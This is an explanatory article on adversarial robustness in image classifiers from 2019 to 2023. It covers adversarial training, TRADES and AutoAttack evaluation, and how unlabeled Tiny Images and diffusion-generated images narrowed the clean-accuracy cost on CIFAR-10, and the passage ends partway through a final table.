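# How extra and generated training data reduced the accuracy cost of adversarial robustness, 2019–2023

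## The claim that robustness costs accuracy, and how the cost is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. A small, deliberately chosen change to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make such a network give the wrong label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and they call a classifier robust if its answers stay correct despite it. Much of their work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

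Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change every color value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. This limit, written 8/255, is called an ℓ∞ limit because it bounds the largest single change. A less common test bounds the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, its ℓ2 norm, at 128/255, or about 0.5. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public collection of models with their test results. Its standard model, which was trained only on unmodified images, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under the 8/255 limit.

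Robust models do far better than standard models under attack, but for years they did markedly worse on ordinary images. One possible explanation is that this loss of accuracy is inherent to the task, so neither better methods nor more data would remove it. The other is that robust training needs more images than CIFAR-10 provides.

### Training a robust model

The standard recipe comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote robust training as a problem with two layers:

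min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss (a measure of error) and S the set of allowed perturbations. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss on this image the most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses θ so that this worst-case loss is low on average. Training on images perturbed in this way is called adversarial training.

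Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point within the limit. It computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value, moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed outside the limit. Then it repeats:

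xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the pulling back. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2 under the limit of 8, and then updated the network on the perturbed images with their true labels. To see whether the approximation was any good, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. That is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst a gradient-based attacker can do, though they conceded that it does not exclude a rare, much worse perturbation. Their robust network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with standard training reached 95.2% on clean images.

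Most of the later work builds on a variant called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors of a model under attack into two groups: images that it gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so near a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation carries them across. TRADES has a term for each. In the notation of Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the loss for one image is

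−log p(y | x) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability on the clean image x. The second compares the network's predictions on x with its predictions on x′, the worst perturbed version within the limit. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This second term does not include the label y, so a network can learn stability from unlabeled images.

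The number β sets the weight of stability against clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a small network, ResNet-18. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On a larger network (WRN-34-10, a Wide ResNet with 34 layers), β = 6 gave 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 95.29% for standard training. If robustness and clean accuracy conflict, one would expect raising β to improve one and reduce the other, as it did on ResNet-18. But the experiment varied β while keeping the network and the 50,000 images fixed, so it doesn't show how the trade-off would change with a larger network or more images.

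### The argument that the cost is inherent

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, for an artificial task, robustness reduces accuracy no matter how much training data is available. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small, on the order of 1/√d.

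Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the correct label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct in more than 99% of cases. This is more accurate than x₁ if, for example, p is 0.95, so a classifier built for clean accuracy will rely on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, cannot turn x₁ from 1 into −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which is what it would be under the opposite label. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls from above 99% to below 1%.

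Their theorem extends this to every classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy against this attacker is at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy can have at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19% robust accuracy.

The 19% cap follows from counting the examples in which x₁ conflicts with the weak features. In 5% of clean examples, x₁ is wrong and the weak features point the other way. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can err on only 1% of all examples, so it can agree with x₁ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, such conflicts make up 95% of the examples, and x₁ is correct in them. The classifier cannot distinguish attacked conflicts from clean ones, so it still agrees with x₁ in at most a fifth of them, which is 19% of all examples. (In the other 5% of attacked examples, every feature points to the wrong class.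 A classifier could get those right only by erring on clean examples where all features agree, and it would then reach the 1% limit much sooner.) The cap rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier that uses only x₁ attains.

The bound does not depend on sample size. It follows from the distribution itself and applies even to the best classifier that someone with full knowledge of the distribution could build, so unlimited data would not help. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues had analyzed a different artificial distribution, in which robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning, but enough examples yield a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that their trade-off does not arise there. The loss of accuracy could therefore be inherent or result from too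 little data, depending on the distribution. Which of the two distributions real photographs resemble, if either, is an empirical question.

One objection to the theorem is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, which suggests that a classifier of natural images can be both. Tsipras and colleagues replied first that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because those networks use brittle features that people ignore. They also replied that even where a perfect classifier exists, networks of the time might get part of their clean accuracy from such features and would lose that part under adversarial training. The second reply is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem because it applies only to networks of the time and doesn't establish a permanent limit.

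The experiments used CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a subset of ImageNet's photographs. On CIFAR-10, a fairly small network had 92.20% clean accuracy after standard training. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% with a perturbation limit of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255, and 79.57% with 8/255. At 8/255, using half clean and half perturbed images in each training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%.

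They also varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two datasets. They attributed this to data augmentation, since the perturbed copies act as additional examples. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. This seems to count against the idea that the loss comes from a shortage of data, but the curves stop at each benchmark's own training set. If a standard model benefits from additional images sooner than a robust one does, the gap between them would first widen and then narrow, and an experiment that ends at 50,000 images could show only the widening.

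Tsipras and colleagues also claimed that robust models learn different features from standard ones. As evidence, they showed that the pixels with the most influence on a robust model's loss trace edges and other visible parts of the object, while those for a standard model look like noise.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because a failed attack does not prove that every other perturbation would fail. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

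Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated figures to two defects of PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also has almost no gradient when the network is very confident. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, yet it can blind the attack. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

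- PGD with cross-entropy loss, but with steps that start large and halve whenever progress stalls;
- the same procedure with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect, aimed at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which minimizes the size of the perturbation needed to change the label, again for nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and uses only the network's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

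An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. The attacks use the same settings for every model, so the result doesn't depend on how well an evaluator tunes them. Croce and Hein applied them to 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points.

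Carmon and colleagues, who added unlabeled photographs to the training set, did one of the better evaluations. They tuned a PGD attack specifically against their model and reported 62.5% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack the figure is 59.53%, and almost the whole drop comes from the attack whose loss is unaffected by rescaling. TRADES fell from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%. The Carmon model therefore leads TRADES by about 6.5 points when AutoAttack tests both. Comparing its reported 62.5% with the AutoAttack result for TRADES would overstate the lead at more than 9 points.

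RobustBench applies this test to submitted models. The leaderboard, described by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), excludes models whose output has zero gradient with respect to the input, models with random components, and models that run an optimization procedure each time they classify an image. Such designs often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. An entry also needs a public paper, and submitters must provide the trained model so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves.

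AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness, so RobustBench flags an entry if the black-box attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. The gradient-based attacks have more information about the model and should do better. The one model flagged in the RobustBench paper had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. If an outside attack lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure.

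A separate column marks models that used external data, meaning real images from outside the benchmark's training set, because such images give a clear advantage in both standard and robust accuracy. Synthetic images do not necessarily count as external data, and one early entry trained on a million of them has only a note under its title and no mark in that column.

### Two measures of the cost

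People use "the gap between robustness and accuracy" for two different quantities. The clean-accuracy penalty is a standard model's clean accuracy minus a robust model's clean accuracy. The clean-to-robust gap is a single model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy. The TRADES model has 84.92% clean accuracy, and the same researchers' standard network has 95.29%, so the penalty is 10.4 points. The TRADES model's robust accuracy is 53.08%, so its clean-to-robust gap is 31.8 points.

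A model can have a small gap between its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, yet a large penalty, meaning that its clean accuracy is far below a standard model's. For example, a program that labels every picture "cat" has no gap, since no perturbation changes its answer, but its penalty on ten equally large classes is about 85 points. The claim that robustness reduces accuracy is about the penalty, while a large gap shows only that attacks still succeed.

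The accuracy penalty depends on the choice of standard model, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that robustness papers rarely report one. He compared the robust models on RobustBench with several standard models. For the 98 models in the CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, the average penalty was 12.0 points against the best standard classifier of any design, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, and 7.6 points against standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. The second comparison is a fairer measure of the penalty inherent to robustness because it excludes accuracy lost by using an older network.

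For WRN-28-10, the Wide ResNet that Carmon and colleagues used, Bunzel's reference is 96.0%, somewhat above the 94.78% of the standard model on RobustBench. Against Bunzel's reference, the TRADES penalty is 11.1 points. External data complicates the comparison further, because additional images can help a standard model too. Carmon and colleagues trained a standard model on the same enlarged set and got 96.4%. Their robust model has a clean accuracy of 89.7%, so its penalty is 6.7 points on equal data and 6.3 against Bunzel's reference.

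## Adding real images without labels

Carmon and colleagues reduced the penalty by adding 500,000 photographs that nobody had labeled by hand to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. They expected this to work because Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had analyzed an artificial task in which robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of such results, calls this difference the sample complexity gap.

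### Why more data should help

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d numerical features. The features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same variance σ² for each feature, so the two classes form round clouds centered on μ and −μ. μ is unknown, but the learner can estimate it by multiplying each training example's features by its label and averaging the results. The classifier then assigns a new point to the class whose estimated center is nearer.

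Carmon and colleagues scaled the task so that n₀ labeled examples give a useful but imperfect clean accuracy. Robust accuracy then takes more examples by a factor of order

ε²√(d/n₀)

where ε is the most that an attacker can change any one feature. With ε = 0.25 and d/n₀ = 10⁶, the factor is 0.0625 × 1,000 = 62.5, before constants.

The factor comes from comparing how far a clean test point lies from the decision boundary with how far an attacker can move it. After training on n examples, a clean test point lies on average about √(n/n₀) standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. This approximation holds in the example while n is well below 1,000n₀. At n = n₀, the distance is one standard deviation, and the classifier labels about 84% of clean points correctly. An attacker who shifts every feature in the most harmful direction can move the point by up to ε(d/n₀)^¼ standard deviations,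 which is 7.9 in the example. The typical point therefore stays correctly classified under attack only when √(n/n₀) exceeds 7.9, so n must exceed 62.5n₀.

If μ were known exactly, a typical point would lie 31.6 standard deviations from the boundary before the attack and almost 24 after it. The best classifier is therefore nearly perfect on both clean and attacked data, which is not the case in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

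Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every learning method, including nonlinear ones. Below a certain number of examples, no method does much better under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer. In Carmon and colleagues' version, this number is the one above divided by 8 log d. In the example, 8 log d is more than 110, so the bound is below n₀. The figure of 62.5 therefore describes the averaging method, and the bound proves a gap for all methods only when d is much larger.

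The gap also depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues showed that in a second task, where every feature is +1 or −1, rounding each feature to the nearer value removes the need for extra examples. They suggested that this is why robustness is comparatively easy to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

The evidence for color photographs was experimental. A Wide ResNet trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 correctly classified almost every training image under attack, but only 47% of the test images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

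### Why the new examples need no labels

Suppose that a first classifier, trained on n₀ labeled examples, guesses the labels of many new ones. Such a guess is a pseudo-label. Multiplying each new example by its pseudo-label and averaging gives

γμ + noise

where γ is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. If two-thirds of the guesses are correct, γ is 1/3. Wrong guesses shorten the estimate of μ, but the classifier depends only on the estimate's direction, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. (The guesses do correlate with the noise along one direction, that of the first classifier, but among so many directions this matters little.)

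Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labeled examples and 288 · ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀ unlabeled ones are enough to reduce the error under attack to 0.1% or less. With true labels, their guarantee has a 4 in place of the 288. The guarantee without the extra labels therefore requires more examples by a constant factor, but only n₀ of them need labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proved a matching result for the case where one labeled example is enough to start.

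Many unlabeled images from the web belong to none of the classes, so self-training needs more of them. If only a fraction α of the new images is relevant and the rest are pure noise, the total number needed grows as 1/α². When half are relevant, self-training needs four times as many as when all are.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the two-stage argument into a training method for neural networks:

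1. Train a standard classifier on the labeled images. Theirs, a WRN-28-10, had a clean accuracy of 96.0%.
2. Let this classifier assign a pseudo-label to every new image.
3. Train a second network on both sets with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as correct. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images, so each new image had a tenth of the weight of an original one.

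The first network does not need to be robust, because it labels only unperturbed images. This makes the method practical, since standard classifiers were already accurate on CIFAR-10.

Carmon and colleagues also tried leaving out the pseudo-labels and applying only the label-free stability term of TRADES to the new images. This gave 83.2% clean accuracy, slightly less than TRADES without new images, and 56.5% accuracy under attack. Full self-training gave 89.7% and 62.5%. The rise in clean accuracy therefore seems to depend on the pseudo-labels, which let the network learn what the new images show as well as where its answers should be stable.

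The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million 32 × 32-pixel pictures that its makers had gathered by entering keywords into search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of this collection, but most of the other pictures show none of its ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for "none of these", using CIFAR-10 and a million random Tiny Images as examples. They removed everything that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, then took the 50,000 pictures in each class with the highest classifier confidence. They estimated that around 90–95% of the selected pictures were relevant, though many of those labeled "frog" or "deer" showed neither animal.

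Uesato and colleagues at first removed only exact copies of test images. Their robust accuracies were roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher than after a stricter search that also removed near-duplicates.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The published TRADES model was slightly larger than the self-trained network, but its accuracy under the same tuned PGD attack was 55.4%, about 7 points lower. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own WRN-28-10 with TRADES and no new images, it reached 84.5% clean accuracy and 54.1% under attack. With the same architecture, then, adding the images raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and accuracy under attack by 8.4 points. A random fifth of the images gave about half of the gain under attack.

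The same images raised the clean accuracy of a standard model by only 0.4 points. This fits the idea that 50,000 images are nearly enough for a standard model but far too few for a robust one. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the standard model, because its labels for the extra images came from a classifier that was already about as accurate as it was.

SVHN allows a cleaner test, since it has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 additional ones with true labels. Carmon and colleagues could hide those labels and measure the loss. They used a limit of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10:

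| Training data for the robust model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under tuned PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labeled + 531,000 pseudo-labeled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labeled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Hiding the labels lowered clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by 0.4 points each, compared with a gain of about 11 points under attack from the extra data. Standard models of the same design had 96.6% clean accuracy when trained on the core set and 98.2% when trained with all the labels. The clean-accuracy penalty fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, even though the standard model also had true labels for every image. Digits are easier to classify than photographs of animals and vehicles, and the attack limit was small, but here more data shrank the penalty as well as raising both accuracies.

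Uesato and colleagues tested the same approach on CIFAR-10 and gained less. Their best model, a 106-layer network trained with 200,000 Tiny Images, had 86.46% clean accuracy. Under MultiTargeted, a strong attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, it had 56.30% accuracy, compared with 52.58% for TRADES. Much of this lead came from the deeper network. At 34 layers, the depth of the TRADES model, the new images added less than a point on either measure. With 500,000 images, clean accuracy fell to 78.34% and accuracy under attack to 48.99%. They attributed the drop to irrelevant pictures. Their selection began with search keywords, and when some classes ran short of suitable pictures, they filled the gaps with duplicates.

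Wrong pseudo-labels did much less damage in adversarial training than in standard training. Uesato and colleagues trained the first classifier on fewer and fewer images, until 48% of its pseudo-labels were wrong. Accuracy under attack hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabeled images. In standard training, clean accuracy fell by almost 0.8 points for every additional point of label error. They argue that the network mainly learns from the new images to keep its answer stable around each picture, which it can learn even from a mislabeled one.

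### Separating data from technique

By 2020 the published models differed in network, loss and training schedule as well as in data. To separate these effects, Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 with the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They measured robust accuracy by combining AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks with MultiTargeted. On two published models, the results were within 0.1 points of those from the full AutoAttack.

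Adding Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images raised this baseline's clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93% and its robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. Bunzel gives 96.0% clean accuracy for a standard WRN-28-10, so the gap in clean accuracy shrank from 11.2 points to 5.1. The runs with new images also used larger batches and processed twice as many images in total, but neither difference explains the gain. Without the new images, clean and robust accuracy were 83.54% and 50.60% with larger batches, and 83.11% and 50.16% with training for twice as long.

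Gowal and colleagues then selected their own sets from Tiny Images with a different classifier. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They took the drop at a million as a sign that lower-ranked images do harm, but 0.23 points is within the variation between their runs. Clean accuracy was between 90.7% and 91.0% for all three sets, so the first 200,000 images provided essentially all of the gain in clean accuracy.

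The ratio of labeled to pseudo-labeled images in each batch also affected robust accuracy. With Carmon and colleagues' images, the best ratio was 3:7, which raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.36%. With the set of a million images, the same change raised it by 1.32 points. Part of the apparent plateau at a million images may therefore come from giving the new images too little weight.

The study also varied the technique, each time with and without the 500,000 images:

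| Change to the baseline | Clean / robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean / robust, with 500,000 new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | 82.74% / 51.91% | 88.36% / 59.45% |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | 87.22% / 53.24% | 92.08% / 61.14% |
| Weight averaging | 84.41% / 52.10% | 90.28% / 59.14% |
| SiLU activation | 85.60% / 51.40% | 91.03% / 59.54% |

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's parameters, θ′, and after each training step moves it slightly toward the current parameters θ:

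θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.995, as in the table, the averaged copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the current weights at each update, and this copy classifies the test images. Robust accuracy on unseen images tends to peak during training and then decline, which is called robust overfitting. The averaged copy's robust accuracy stayed near its peak for about 25 passes through the data, which made it easier to choose when to stop training.

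An activation function is the rule each unit of a network uses to turn its input into an output. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative inputs to zero, and its graph has a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU's graph is a smooth curve. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the improvement, since another smooth function, softplus, did slightly worse than ReLU.

The new images added 6 points of clean accuracy, far more than any change of technique in the table. Gowal and colleagues tried twelve network sizes, and none exceeded 87.3% clean accuracy without the new images. The smallest network trained with them had 90.93%.

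The contrast is sharper in their final models, which combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a much larger network, WRN-70-16. Without new images, this combination raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 57.20%, more than 6 points above the baseline, but clean accuracy was 85.29%, almost exactly where it had started. With new images from Tiny Images, the best model had 91.10% clean and 65.88% robust accuracy. Better technique had thus improved robustness at a nearly constant clean accuracy, and it took more pictures to raise both. (The choice of TRADES contributed to this, as it gives up about 2 points of clean accuracy for 1 of robust accuracy.)

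The same recipe gave similar results in two other settings. Under the ℓ2 limit of 128/255, new images raised clean accuracy from 90.90% to 94.74% and robust accuracy from 74.50% to 80.53%. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with a hundred classes, they raised clean accuracy from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In the summer of 2020, the creators of Tiny Images at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the collection offline and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs, with offensive pictures filed under them. The creators had taken their search keywords automatically from WordNet, a database of English words, and had not screened the results. They judged the collection too large, and its pictures too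 small, to clean up reliably by hand. The subsets that Carmon and colleagues and others had already extracted remained in circulation, and Gowal and colleagues' study that autumn still relied on them. Researchers who followed the creators' request needed another source of images.

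## Replacing real images with augmented and generated ones

Without Tiny Images, researchers had to extend CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, either by altering them or by training a generative model on them to produce new ones. Altering images, known as data augmentation, is routine in standard training, but it had repeatedly failed to help in adversarial training, for a reason related to robust overfitting.

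### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can lower a network's accuracy on attacked test images, whereas a standard network's test accuracy usually holds steady or improves with longer training. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on attacked training images. TRADES showed the same decline. On ImageNet, further training of a published robust model lowered its accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 14.5%.

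The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on a few held-out images. With it, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy under the PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, compared with the 56.6% they had reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress in training methods since 2017 had therefore come from stopping training at a good moment.

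Rice and colleagues also tried two common augmentations on a smaller network, ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, and mixup blends two images and their labels. At the end of training, accuracy under attack was at best 51.2% with cutout and 50.9% with mixup, while early stopping alone gave 53.1%. Mild settings did not prevent the overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from fitting the data well. Only Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 pseudo-labeled images clearly improved on early stopping, reaching 59.8% at the best point in training.

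### Augmentation with weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, made augmentation work by combining it with weight averaging. They reasoned that averaging the recent versions of a network helps most when those versions are about equally good. Under robust overfitting, each version is worse than the one before, so their average gets worse too. An augmentation that stops this decline should make averaging more useful, even if it improves no single version. Mixup behaved this way. Without averaging, its best accuracy under attack was below that of ordinary random cropping, but with averaging it rose throughout training and ended higher.

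The best augmentation was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another. On WRN-28-10, it raised clean accuracy from 84.32% to about 86% and robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.50%. On the larger WRN-70-16, clean accuracy rose from 86.02% to 87.25% and robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07%. AutoAugment and RandAugment, which combine changes such as rotations and color shifts, had been tuned for standard classifiers. They raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

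Real extra images still helped much more. With 500,000 images from Tiny Images, the same WRN-28-10 reached 89.42% clean and 63.05% robust accuracy. Altered copies probably helped less because they stay close to their originals. For each of 10,000 CutMix images, Rebuffi and colleagues searched for the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other CutMix images. The closest match was a training image in 84% of cases and a test image in only 4%. For images from Tiny Images, the shares were 30% and 29%.

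### Training on generated images

A generative model can produce new images rather than altered copies of existing ones. Rebuffi and colleagues had the most success with DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. Diffusion models are networks trained to remove noise from images. They create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Trained with a million DDPM images and CutMix, WRN-70-16 reached 88.54% clean accuracy and 64.20% robust accuracy.

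Largely the same team set out the method in full later that year. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, followed the self-training of Carmon and colleagues, but with generated images in place of pictures from Tiny Images. They trained both the generative model and the standard classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels on the original training set alone. The robust classifier then learns from a mixture of original and generated images by minimizing

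α · E over training images [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E over generated images [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, f(x)) ]

where f is the standard classifier, which had 95.68% clean accuracy, and α is the weight of the original images. With α = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 0 the robust classifier sees only generated images. In practice they used the TRADES loss and sampled a fixed set of images in advance, usually a million.

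Generated images help even though the generative model was trained only on the same 50,000 images. Its samples add no new observations, but they approximate what lies between and around the training images, apparently better than adversarial training does by itself. If so, some of the information that seemed to be missing from the training set was already there, and the classifier failed to extract it.

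Gowal and colleagues derived conditions under which generated images would be as good as unlimited real ones. For a network of limited capacity, it is enough that the standard classifier labels every realistic image correctly and that the generator produces realistic images exactly as often as they occur in reality. For an idealized network with unlimited capacity, the generator can be much worse. It must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image, and it must never produce an image that is within the attack limit of a realistic one but that the standard classifier labels differently. Other unrealistic images then do no harm, because such a network can fit them without doing worse on realistic ones.

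These ideal conditions don't predict how much an imperfect generator will help. The experiments suggest that generated images can still help when conditions are far from ideal. When a standard classifier with only 74.47% accuracy supplied the pseudo-labels for DDPM images, WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the more accurate classifier.

Even a very crude generator helped. For each class, it was a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the 5,000 training images, each compressed to 200 numbers, and it produced 100,000 samples. Although these samples are extremely blurry, adding them to the original images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when the mixture was 80% original. That is the best of several mixtures, and repeated runs of the baseline varied by about 0.4 points, so the exact gain is uncertain. But every mixture with 50% to 90% original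 images did better than the original images alone.

### Comparing generators

The other generators in the comparison were VDVAE, which decodes images from a compressed random code, and two generative adversarial networks (GANs), BigGAN and StyleGAN2. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of features that a fixed image-recognition network computes from real and generated images. A lower FID means the generated images' features are statistically closer to those of real images.

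With WRN-28-10 and a million images from each generator, at the best mixture, the results were:

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy | Largest gain in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% | – |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 55.37% | not reported |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | none |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.27 points |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.45 points |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | 2.05 points |

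(The gains in clean accuracy are the largest at any mixture, which need not be the mixture with the best robust accuracy.)

BigGAN's weakness seems to be a lack of variety. A network trained only on BigGAN images was 51.6 percentage points more accurate under attack on new BigGAN images than on real test images. For DDPM, this difference was 5.7 points.

DDPM's lead over StyleGAN2 is harder to explain, since StyleGAN2 has the better FID and gave the larger gain in clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had memorized some of the training set, because its samples resembled training images slightly more often than test images (28.1% against 27.2%), while DDPM's were evenly split. This is weak evidence, since chance alone could produce a difference that small with 10,000 samples.

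"Improving Robustness using Generated Data" (2021) reported its best CIFAR-10 result with 100 million DDPM images and five times as much training. Its WRN-70-16 reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy. In 2020, the same architecture trained with real images from Tiny Images had reached 91.10% and 65.88%. Generated images therefore matched the robust accuracy reached with real ones, but clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

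On ImageNet the gain was small. Five million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30% under a perturbation limit of 4/255, and clean accuracy hardly changed, from 68.74% to 68.78%. A smaller network, ResNet-50, gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, so limited capacity may partly explain the result. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, but only about 1,300 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the size of its training set may not explain the small gain.

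### A better diffusion model

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model, and otherwise kept close to the training procedure of Rebuffi and colleagues. With 50 million generated images, WRN-70-16 reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, exceeding the best results that Rebuffi and colleagues had achieved with Tiny Images (92.23% and 66.56%). The smaller WRN-28-10 reached 92.44% and 67.31% with 20 million images. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points below Bunzel's reference of 96.0% for a standard WRN-28-10, while the 84.32% model without added data is 11.7 points below.

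To see how the number of images matters, they trained WRN-28-10 with different amounts while keeping the number of training steps fixed. In the table, the left figure in each pair is from the best point in training and the right one from the end:

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% / 82.59% | 54.37% / 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% / 87.47% | 58.85% / 53.42% |
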